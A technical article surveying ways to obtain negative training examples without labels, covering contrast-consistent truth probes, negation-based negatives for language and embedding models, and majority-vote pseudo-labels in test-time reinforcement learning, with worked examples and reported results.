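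They also describe a way to tell which group is false without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups. If the grouping is right, exactly one of them is true, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. The group the probe puts it in is therefore the false one. This works only if the model correctly represents whether combined statements are true. Using a handful of questions with known answers would be simpler, but would require a few labels.

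### How well the probe answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced "Yes" and "No". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The models are old, and two of them had already been trained on a labelled dataset of logical inferences.

CCS only reads out answers, but a developer could use those answers to build preference pairs, with the statement that the probe classifies as false as the rejected response. At 71.2% accuracy, about 29% of the rejected responses would be true.

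The CCS loss seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues also tried finding the direction along which the differences between the two activations in each pair vary most. This reached 70.1% without either term of the CCS loss, so most of the benefit probably comes from building and normalising the pairs.

The best reason to look inside the model is that its activations may encode the right answer when its output is wrong. When Burns and colleagues put questions with absurd answers before the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, putting correctly answered questions before the prompt had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA without leading it to imitate errors.

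### Probes that find something else

A probe can reach a low loss without detecting truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe that tracks any yes/no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could output (1, 0) for every question with an even number of words and (0, 1) for every other question. Its probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero.

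The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favour probes that track truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues made prompts from film reviews, adding "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. Probes trained on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

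Normalising the halves does not prevent this. Subtracting each half's average removes the average effect of ending in "Yes", but it leaves the combination "Yes with Banana, or No with Shed" in place, because that combination occurs in half of the "Yes" texts and half of the "No" texts. If the model's activations represent this combination, the probe can use it.

The problem also occurs with more realistic data. When Canavan and colleagues added sycophancy to mathematics problems, so that some solutions agreed with the user whether or not they were correct, every method became less accurate. Varying grammatical tense had almost no effect, presumably because tense is less prominent in the activations. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining several probes helped only sometimes.

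A developer who used such a probe to choose negatives could penalise one side's political statements while believing she was penalising falsehoods, and the loss would not show the mistake. She can find some of these errors by comparing the probe's outputs with obvious features of the text, but only for features she thinks to check.

### Penalising the original word

A developer can avoid working out whether a statement or its negation is false by giving the model a sentence and telling it to treat that sentence as true. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm et al., 2021) did this with BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. BERT often gave the same answer to "The capital of Cuba is ___" and "The capital of Cuba is not ___".

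They took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them with a program that applies grammatical rules. A native speaker judged 94 of 100 negations correct. Each training input was an original sentence followed by its negation with one word missing, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___." The unlikelihood loss then trained the model to give the original word, "soul", a lower probability.

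The original sentence must come before the negated one because the negated sentence may well be true on its own. "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" is plausible for most people, so penalising "improvements" in it would create a false negative. If the sentence follows "He advocated navigational improvements", the word contradicts the preceding text, whatever the historical facts. When Hosseini and colleagues left out the original sentence, the model did poorly on both negated and ordinary statements.

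Training also had to prevent the model from avoiding the original word everywhere, so in half of the constructed pairs the second sentence was a copy of the first. For these pairs, training kept the model's predictions for the missing word close to those of the original BERT. The resulting model, BERTNOT, gave a wrong first answer to about 4% of negated factual statements, compared with 9% for BERT, and its accuracy on the versions without negation hardly changed. For "iOS is not developed by ___", its first choice was "Microsoft" instead of "Apple".

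No one had to label the training sentences, although the negation program relied on a trained grammatical parser. The benefit was less clear on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. After further training on each task, accuracy on examples with negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on the smallest dataset, but by less than two points on the two larger ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that longer training on the larger datasets made the model forget what it had learned about negation.

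### Negation in current models

Modern models still make this kind of error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked them again with a "not" inserted. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer on about 52% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on about 40%. Six open models ranged from 37% to 71%. Yoon and colleagues had checked that the questions were unambiguous, but some models may still have treated the "not" as a slip, since people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain.

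The more confident models were in an answer, the more often they repeated it. Inside Gemma 3 12B, negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris" for capitals. If the original answer has strong support, these effects may not be enough to change the output. If the original answer is itself the default, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

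*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in six smaller open models. Given two possible answers, the models chose the right one for 92% to 97% of ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. They completed sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding the negation shifted their preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases. Disabling attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

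This gives some support for judging contrast pairs by activations instead of outputs, since the middle of a network may process a "not" that doesn't affect the output. It is also a reason not to let a model pick the false half of a pair by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two statements. If the model mostly responds to the words around the "not", it may assign a higher probability to a familiar falsehood than to an unfamiliar truth.

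Yoon and colleagues also tested whether training could solve the problem. They trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one dataset and evaluated it on five others. The training methods included the unlikelihood loss that BERTNOT uses, DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and their own method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT).

| Training | Answer changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Answer diversity |
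|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |
| SFT | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |

An answer is of the right kind if it belongs to the same category as the original, such as another city in place of "Madrid". Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each category. The unlikelihood loss and DPO taught the model to avoid the original answer, but making "Madrid" less likely does not ensure that another city replaces it, and more than 40% of the model's new answers were of the wrong kind.

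SFT had the opposite problem, producing answers of the right kind but repeating the same few. On new questions from the training dataset, diversity fell to 8.0%, meaning a single answer made up about 92% of responses within a category. Such a model can correctly answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" with "Paris", but it will fail when asked about France.

ALiT amplifies the change that negation causes in the model's scores. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" scores 6 on the ordinary question, and negation changes these to 8 and 7. "Madrid" still scores higher. If ALiT doubles the changes, the scores become 6 and 8, and "Paris" scores higher. ALiT then trains the model to match the new scores. It requires a larger lead for the alternative when the model was more confident in its original answer.

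ALiT can produce these training targets without an answer key, but they are correct only if the model's original answer was right. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, ALiT makes it less likely to answer "Sydney" to "What is not the capital of Australia?", even though that answer would be correct. Gemma correctly answered only 21.9% of the ordinary test questions from the training dataset, so such false negatives could be common without a check against known answers. BERTNOT avoids this problem because the sentence before the blank determines which word is wrong.

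### Negated sentences as hard negatives

Negation is also useful for training text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and other programs use to compare the meaning of texts. A negated sentence is a hard negative because it shares almost every word with the original, unlike the unrelated sentences that usually serve as negatives in contrastive training.

*SDA* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) added a negated sentence to each training example as a hard negative. For "He travelled widely in Europe", the positive might be "He must have travelled widely in Europe" and the hard negative "He didn't travel widely in Europe". The negated sentence is still about the same man and subject, so it should not end up as far from the original as a sentence about cooking. The loss therefore subtracts a margin of 0.5 from its similarity to the original. A negated sentence with a similarity of 0.95 is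 then pushed away as strongly as an unrelated sentence with a similarity of 0.45.

Adding the negated sentences raised the average score on seven tests of sentence similarity from 78.16 to 79.60. More than half of this gain came from one test, SICK-R, where the sentences compared have more words in common. The training sentences had no labels, but the researchers used a labelled development set to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep.

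If every hard negative contains a "not" and no positive does, the network may learn to react to the word instead of the meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used more varied negatives by having GPT-3.5 negate each sentence in four ways, including with opposites and with words such as "no" and "never". For a sentence about a plane in flight, one negative is "The yellow plane is grounded", which contains no negation word. Their positives were less certain versions of the original sentence, and some contained a "not", as in "It's not entirely clear".

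Before this training, the embedding model gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85. Accuracy also rose from 8.1% to 40.6% on a search test where the right document depends on a negation and guessing would score 25%. But the average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

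The same weakness appears when a rewrite reverses an opinion without an explicit "not". In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) had GPT-4o write two versions of real comments from online debates. One kept the wording but reversed the stance, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal", and the other kept the stance but changed the wording. On 875 such examples, four embedding models placed the version with the same stance closer to the original only 6.3% to 48.3% of the time. On real comments, where people who agree often use similar words, the same models predicted participants' preferences 58% to 65% of the time.

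Blair and colleagues then used such rewrites as training data. They divide similarity into a part that reflects stance and a part that reflects wording. Suppose stance favours the right version by 0.20 and wording favours the wrong one by 0.25. The model then ranks the wrong version higher by 0.05, but if training halves the weight on wording, it ranks the right version higher by 0.075. They prove that reducing this weight lowers the expected loss when wording favours the wrong version on average. These results concern embeddings, so they do not show how often a model that generates text confuses the two stances.

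### Statements that do not negate cleanly

All these methods need statements with a clear negation. Burns and colleagues apply their constraint only to clear-cut questions, but many real questions are vague. "Is a two-hour film long?" has no definite answer, and the most reasonable probability might be 0.5 for both the statement and its negation, which the confidence term in CCS penalises.

A question can also presuppose something false. If a company has never overcharged anyone, both answers to "Has the company stopped overcharging its customers?" are misleading. A probe that gives each answer a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.65, which it can reduce by giving one of the answers a high probability.

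Canavan and colleagues saw similar overconfidence when they mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed answer. The methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One method, which repeatedly used a model's own earlier labels as examples, eventually labeled every politically liberal answer as correct.

Opposites cause a different problem, because a statement and its opposite can both be false. "All the tests passed" and "None of the tests passed" are both false if only some passed. The correct negation of the first is "Not all the tests passed". Automatic negation can also drop part of the meaning. In the data from Truong and colleagues, one sentence reported that the Red Cross had counted 400 dead and that Mexican officials disputed the number. GPT-3.5 negated it as "400 were not dead". Both sentences could be true, because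 the officials may have been right.

A second negation should restore a sentence's original meaning, so Zhu and colleagues used double negation to create positives such as "It is not the fact that he didn't travel widely in Europe". But their rules could also turn "I'm hungry more" into "I'm not hungry no more", which many speakers would take to mean the opposite. Positives made with double negation gave lower average scores than those made by adding punctuation or verbs such as "must".

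Models also make more errors when a statement contains several negations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a study by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation and 100% of the time when it contained a compound one. In the paper's own tests, accuracy could change dramatically depending on whether a prompt expressed the same negation with a prefix or with "not". A developer can therefore check examples without labels by writing each negation in both forms and dropping the pairs where the model's judgement changes.

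## Marking wrong answers by votes among samples

If a model answers the same mathematics problem 32 times and gives ten different answers, at least nine of those ten answers are wrong, because the problem has only one right answer. A developer knows this without an answer key, but she still has to work out which answers are wrong. The usual approach is to count how often each answer appears, on the assumption that correct solutions lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones.

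Voting requires a program that can extract and compare final answers, so it suits mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions better than essays. Even in mathematics, a program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers will split the votes for that value.

### The most frequent answer as the label

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers:

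1. The policy writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program extracts the final answers.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions. Those that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. GRPO updates the policy with these rewards.

TTRL never explicitly marks an answer as wrong, but under GRPO every answer other than the most frequent one is an implicit negative.

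Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average on four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training, the average single answer was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which is possible because the votes improve as the model does. The gains were smaller on harder questions. On MATH-500, a 1.5B model gained 45.4 points at the easiest of five levels and 16.8 at the hardest.

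TTRL worked on AIME 2024 even though the pseudo-label was initially right for only 37% of the questions. At that point, 92% of the rewards were still correct. When the pseudo-label is wrong, a different wrong answer still fails to match it and correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 5 of 32 samples, the right answer appears twice, and the other 25 samples contain various other mistakes. TTRL gives the wrong reward to seven samples and the correct reward to 25, or 78%. That percentage overstates the quality of the training signal, because GRPO weights the rarer reward in a group more heavily. Each sample of the winning answer has an advantage of 2.32, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.43. The 25 correct rewards therefore account for only 46% of the total absolute advantage, while half of the total goes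 to making a wrong answer more likely.

Yu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weighting is harmful in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the normalised advantages with fixed ones, so that a small majority no longer received extra weight. With this change, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

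Taking more samples does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two causes of error. The majority among the samples can differ from the answer the model gives most often in the long run, and that answer can itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 33 raises the probability that the majority is right from 68% to about 88%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same increase lowers that probability from 32% to about 12%.

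Wang and colleagues also tried TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and training collapsed in three of them. They evaluated every model at the end of training instead of at its best point, because a developer without labels would not know when to stop.

### The most frequent answer against the least frequent

Votes can also produce preference pairs. In ScPO, the method from *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the policy generates eight solutions to a problem. A solution with the most frequent answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least frequent answer becomes the rejected response. The developer drops the problem if the most frequent answer has too few votes.

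Each pair's loss is weighted by the difference in votes between its two answers, divided by the number of samples. Suppose five of eight solutions give 42, two give 40 and one gives 36. The chosen response is then a solution that gives 42, the rejected response is the one that gives 36, and the weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The two solutions that give 40 are not used. The loss combines DPO with a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

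After two rounds, Llama-3 8B had the following accuracy:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17% | 14.46% |
| Imitating majority solutions, without negatives | 56.71% | 16.96% |
| Pairs ranked by an external reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% |
| ScPO | 63.91% | 19.72% |
| Pairs built from known answers | 64.29% | 20.32% |

ScPO came within one point of training with known answers. It also did better than imitation alone, which suggests that the rejected responses helped, although the weighting by votes contributed too. When Prasad and colleagues weighted every pair equally, accuracy on GSM8K after the first round was 58.53% instead of 61.03%.

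The minimum number of votes has a large effect. On MATH, Prasad and colleagues used known answers to measure how much more often the chosen response was right than the rejected one:

| Minimum share of votes | Difference in accuracy within pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.44% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.34% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.36% |
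| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.76% |

Requiring a larger share of the votes gives pairs with fewer labeling errors, but a 70% minimum probably left too few pairs to learn from. Only about a quarter of the original MATH problems had a clear majority, so Prasad and colleagues had a model write additional problems.

The training problems have no labels, but for both GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 problems with known answers to choose settings and decide which version of the model to keep.

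Negatives also become harder to find as training continues, because the model becomes more consistent and all eight solutions may give the same answer. Prasad and colleagues therefore drew eight more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. This finds more errors, but they may be errors the model rarely makes at its normal temperature.

The least frequent answer seems safer to use as a negative than the second most frequent one. When Yu, He and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but answers of medium frequency could be either. Their method, DDRL, discards the medium group and takes its negatives from the rarest answers. The benefit of this choice is less clear, since adding it to TTRL changed the average score on three benchmarks by +0.2, −0.3 and +3.4 points for three different models.

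### Penalising every sample when agreement is low

If no answer has many votes, a developer has little reason to reward any of them, but she can be more confident that most are wrong. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) supports relying on the negatives in such cases. It reports experiments in which models were trained without labels to find the part of a screen that an instruction refers to. Training only on supposedly correct answers gave small gains that later disappeared. Training only on supposedly wrong answers worked much better, and combining the two helped further.

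RESTRAIN, which Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, proposed, applies this idea to whole groups of samples. The policy writes 16 solutions per prompt. If the most frequent answer has fewer than $\kappa$ votes, the method treats all 16 solutions as wrong and gives each a reward of 0. GRPO would learn nothing from equal rewards, so the method subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from every advantage:

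$$\tilde A_i = 0 - \delta$$

The best settings were $\kappa = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. With these settings, if no answer appears more than twice, every solution in the group has an advantage of −1, with no positive advantages to balance the negative ones.

Above the threshold, RESTRAIN uses each distinct answer in turn as the pseudo-label, calculates the GRPO loss for each, and combines the losses with weights that favour frequent answers. Suppose the 16 samples contain answer A eight times, B five times and C three times, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ignoring GRPO's limits on step size, the combined advantages are 0.35 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.59 for C. TTRL would give A an advantage of 1, and B and C −1 each. RESTRAIN still treats B as a negative but penalises it much less than TTRL does, in case B is right.

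A third part of the method gives less weight to prompts to which the original model gave inconsistent answers. These weights stay fixed during training. When Yu, Su and colleagues recalculated them from the current policy instead, training collapsed after about 100 steps.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base with RESTRAIN on 14,000 mathematics problems without the answers raised its average score on six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%. TTRL reached 42.2%, and GRPO with known answers reached 51.4%. RESTRAIN came close to GRPO partly because of MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions on which it scored 7.2 points higher. On the other five benchmarks, it scored 2.0 points lower on average.

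Without the penalty, the average was only 42.1%. But the penalty helped only within a narrow range of settings:

| $\delta$, with $\kappa = 3$ | Average score | $\kappa$, with $\delta = 1$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 2 | 42.5% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 3 | 51.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 5 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 39.1% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 37.9% | – | – |

Lowering $\kappa$ from 3 votes to 2 reduced performance by 8.5 points. With $\delta = 5$, the model was no better after training than before. The result for $\kappa = 8$ may be a mistake, because the paper lists the same six scores for a different experiment, in which the researchers removed the weighting of answers.

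These comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results. Training needed no labels, but a developer would need some labelled questions to find which settings work for her model.

### Penalising only rare and uncertain answers

In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) choose individual answers as negatives instead of penalising the whole group. Their method, SCRL, also considers how uncertain the model was while writing each solution, measured by token entropy. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A solution's entropy is the average over its tokens, and an answer's entropy is the average over the solutions that reach it.

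The rules depend on each answer's share of the votes:

- The most frequent answer is positive if its share is at least 0.375 and exceeds the next share by more than 0.125. Otherwise no answer is positive.
- An answer is negative if its share is below 0.125 and its entropy is at least the average for all solutions to that prompt.
- All remaining answers have no label.

With 32 samples, a positive answer needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five, and a negative answer can have at most three votes.

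Yan and colleagues describe this as the first use of negative supervision in test-time reinforcement learning, but RESTRAIN had applied an explicit penalty five months earlier, and its experiments included training on unlabelled test questions. Yan and colleagues themselves compare SCRL with RESTRAIN and describe RESTRAIN as penalising inconsistent solutions. SCRL is new in a narrower sense, because it uses both rarity and entropy to select particular answers to penalise.

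For a solution with answer $a$, the reward is

$$R = p(a)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ positive}] + (p(a) - 0.125)\,\mathbb{1}[a \text{ negative}] - 0.1\,(H(a) - \bar H)$$

where $p(a)$ is the answer's share of the votes, $H(a)$ is its entropy and $\bar H$ is the prompt's average. Each indicator is 1 if the answer has that label and 0 otherwise. A rarer negative gets a larger penalty, and the last term slightly favours answers that the model wrote with less uncertainty.

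### Two prompts with 32 samples

On the first prompt, answer A has a clear majority. The average entropy is 0.247. The last two columns show GRPO applied to all 32 samples, although in training both methods update on only half of them.

| Answer | Votes | Share | Entropy | SCRL label | TTRL advantage | SCRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.563 | 0.22 | Positive | 0.88 | 0.88 |
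| B | 7 | 0.219 | 0.27 | None | −1.13 | −1.10 |
| C | 4 | 0.125 | 0.30 | None | −1.13 | −1.11 |
| D | 2 | 0.063 | 0.33 | Negative | −1.13 | −1.34 |
| E | 1 | 0.031 | 0.20 | None | −1.13 | −1.07 |

C has exactly 0.125 of the votes, so it is not rare enough to be marked negative. E is rare enough, but its entropy is below average. SCRL marks only D as negative, but this makes little difference to the update. The positive reward for A raises the group's mean so far that B, C and E also lose probability, almost as much as under TTRL.

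On the second prompt, A has only one more vote than B. The average entropy is 0.283.

| Answer | Votes | Share | Entropy | SCRL label | TTRL advantage | SCRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.281 | 0.28 | None | 1.60 | 0.37 |
| B | 8 | 0.250 | 0.27 | None | −0.63 | 0.42 |
| C | 6 | 0.188 | 0.29 | None | −0.63 | 0.32 |
| D | 3 | 0.094 | 0.34 | Negative | −0.63 | −1.57 |
| E | 3 | 0.094 | 0.24 | None | −0.63 | 0.58 |
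| F | 2 | 0.063 | 0.33 | Negative | −0.63 | −3.15 |
| G | 1 | 0.031 | 0.22 | None | −0.63 | 0.68 |

TTRL strongly reinforces A, which is probably a mistake when so few samples agree. SCRL gives no answer a positive label, but its penalties on D and F pull the group's mean below zero, so the unlabelled answers A, B, C, E and G all gain probability. At most one of these five can be right, and SCRL does not choose between them.

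With a minimum vote share of 50%, ScPO would use the first prompt and drop the second. RESTRAIN's threshold of three votes out of 16 corresponds to six out of 32, so RESTRAIN would not penalise the whole group on either prompt.

### How much SCRL improves on TTRL

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks separately, using 32 samples per question:

| Benchmark | TTRL | SCRL | Difference |
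|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 26.9% | +10.1 |
| AMC | 65.7% | 66.9% | +1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 85.7% | 85.6% | −0.1 |
| Minerva | 14.5% | 41.6% | +27.1 |
| GPQA | 25.5% | 25.4% | −0.1 |
| Average | 41.6% | 49.3% | +7.7 |

About 71% of the average gain comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that often involve physics. TTRL became unstable on Minerva, and the 14.5% is TTRL's best score before its performance fell. Avoiding this collapse is an advantage, but the collapse happened on only one of the five benchmarks. On the other four, SCRL's average gain was 2.8 points, almost all of it from AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With 64 samples, the average gain without Minerva was 1.9 points.

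On Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 29.5% on Minerva, below TTRL's 31.6%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the necessary physics knowledge and rarely reached a clear majority. Solutions also expressed the same answer in different forms or with different rounding. This splits the votes for a correct answer, which can keep it from being labeled positive and may even make each form rare enough to be labeled negative.

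The negatives do seem to matter. Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and trained Qwen2.5-3B again:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| Full SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Without negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| Negative labels without the entropy test | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| Positive label for any majority | 3.9% | 41.8% |

On AMC, most of the gain remains without negative labels. On AIME 2025, where agreement is low, the model did not improve without them, and the entropy test more than doubled its score. The strict rule for positives also helped on AIME but not on AMC. These differences are small, since 4.8 points on AIME 2025 is about one and a half problems.

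SCRL labels its training samples without known answers, and its thresholds were the same in all experiments. But Yan and colleagues compared thresholds using the known answers to AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. SCRL's results were less sensitive to the limit for negatives than RESTRAIN's were to its settings. Halving the limit to 0.0625 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on these benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.2 points.

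### The risk to a rare correct answer

Suppose the model reaches the correct answer to a difficult problem with a probability of only 0.05 per sample. With 32 independent samples, the number of correct solutions $X$ follows a binomial distribution. SCRL considers the answer rare if it appears one, two or three times:

$$P(1 \le X \le 3) = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\binom{32}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{32-k} \approx 0.326 + 0.266 + 0.140 \approx 0.73$$

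The correct answer is absent from the samples in 19% of cases and gets the four votes it needs to be safe in only 7%. In the other 73%, it appears but gets fewer than four votes, so only the entropy test can keep it from becoming a negative.

More samples make this more likely. With 64, the limit is seven votes, and the probability rises to about 95%, because the correct answer almost always appears and its share settles near 0.05. The risk falls when the model is better at the problem. If each sample has a 0.2 probability of being correct, the correct answer appears but falls below the threshold in only 9% of groups of 32.

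It is uncertain how often the entropy test would keep such an answer from being marked wrong. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of solutions from Qwen2.5-3B before training. On AIME 2024, it averaged 0.208 for correct solutions and 0.288 for incorrect ones. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where correct solutions averaged 0.245 and incorrect ones 0.272. The average for correct solutions was below the overall average on all four benchmarks tested.

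But these averages combine easy and hard problems. A model probably writes with less uncertainty on easy problems and also gets more of them right, which would produce a gap even if entropy could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. The test has to distinguish right from wrong answers to a single prompt, where a rare correct solution may contain several steps to which the model assigns low probability. SCRL will penalise the correct answer in about 37% of groups if the test fails to protect half of these answers, and in about 15% if it fails to protect one in five.

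Yan and colleagues report that SCRL's negative labels were almost always accurate on AMC, meaning that nearly all the answers it penalised were wrong. This accuracy doesn't measure how many rare correct answers it penalised. If SCRL marks 15 solutions to a problem as negative and one of them is correct, its negative labels are still 93% accurate, even though it may have penalised the only correct solution in the group.

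Frequency and entropy can also reflect the model's mistakes, and *TRUER* (2026) points out that when they do, they may not be enough to recover a correct minority answer. For example, entropy can be low for a solution that contains a common misconception and high for an unusual but correct argument.

RESTRAIN has no separate test to protect a rare correct answer. If each sample has a 5% chance of giving the correct answer, that answer appears once or twice among 16 samples about 52% of the time. If no other answer reaches three votes either, RESTRAIN penalises correct and wrong solutions equally.

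## What the loss does with a negative

After finding negatives, a developer has to choose a loss that makes them less likely, and the two common choices differ in which text they push down hardest. The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, pushes hardest on tokens with high probability and hardly affects those that are already unlikely. DPO and GRPO instead lower $\log p$, which pushes hardest on unlikely text, apart from the weights that each method adds. In both cases, the probability removed from a negative goes to other outputs, and the negative doesn't determine which ones.

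### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop language models from repeating themselves. They found that when a model trained only on positive examples always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

The token-level version of their loss works on human text. At each position $t$, it raises the probability of the actual next token $x_t$ and lowers that of every token in a set of negatives $C_t$:

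$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared, except $x_t$ itself. Suppose a text reads "The dog chased the cat, and the bird watched." When the model has to predict "bird", the negatives include "dog", "chased" and "cat". The rule produces some false negatives, because "dog" would also have been a sensible word there.

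In the sequence-level version, the model continues a passage, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. These negatives are on-policy, meaning the model generated them itself. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to dialogue and question answering. On a dataset of long answers to everyday questions, the share of repeated word sequences within an answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5%. They also used the loss to reduce contradictions, which did require labels. They penalised every token of the second sentence in each pair that an existing dataset marked as contradictory.

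Penalising every token in a negative example also penalises words that are not wrong. If a character has said "I have two cats", the reply "I have never owned a pet" is a contradiction, but many consistent replies could also start with "I have". BERTNOT avoided this problem by penalising only one word in each negated sentence.

### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a question has four possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The model calculates a score $z_i$ for each answer, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training changes the logits. If it lowers $\log p_c$ for some answer $c$, one gradient step of size 1 changes them by

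$$\Delta z_c = p_c - 1, \qquad \Delta z_i = p_i \ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

The penalised answer's logit falls, and the logit of each other answer rises in proportion to that answer's current probability. The most likely of these other answers therefore gets the largest increase.

| Answer | Before | Lower $\log p$ of the last | Lower $\log p$ of the first | Unlikelihood on the last | Unlikelihood on the first |
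|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.701 | 0.441 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 0.405 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| Last | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

When a training step lowers $\log p$ of the last answer, the first answer's probability rises by about ten percentage points, although the last answer's probability was only 1%. The rest of the gain comes from the second and third answers, which the step did not penalise. After three such steps, the first answer has a probability of 0.95 and the second only 0.04. Penalising the first answer instead makes all three alternatives more likely.

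For small steps, an answer other than $c$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_c$$

This follows because an answer gains probability only when its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all logits. The sum of the squared probabilities here is about 0.54. If training penalises the last answer, the limit is 0.53, and only the first answer's probability exceeds it. If training penalises the first answer, the limit is negative, so every other answer gains probability.

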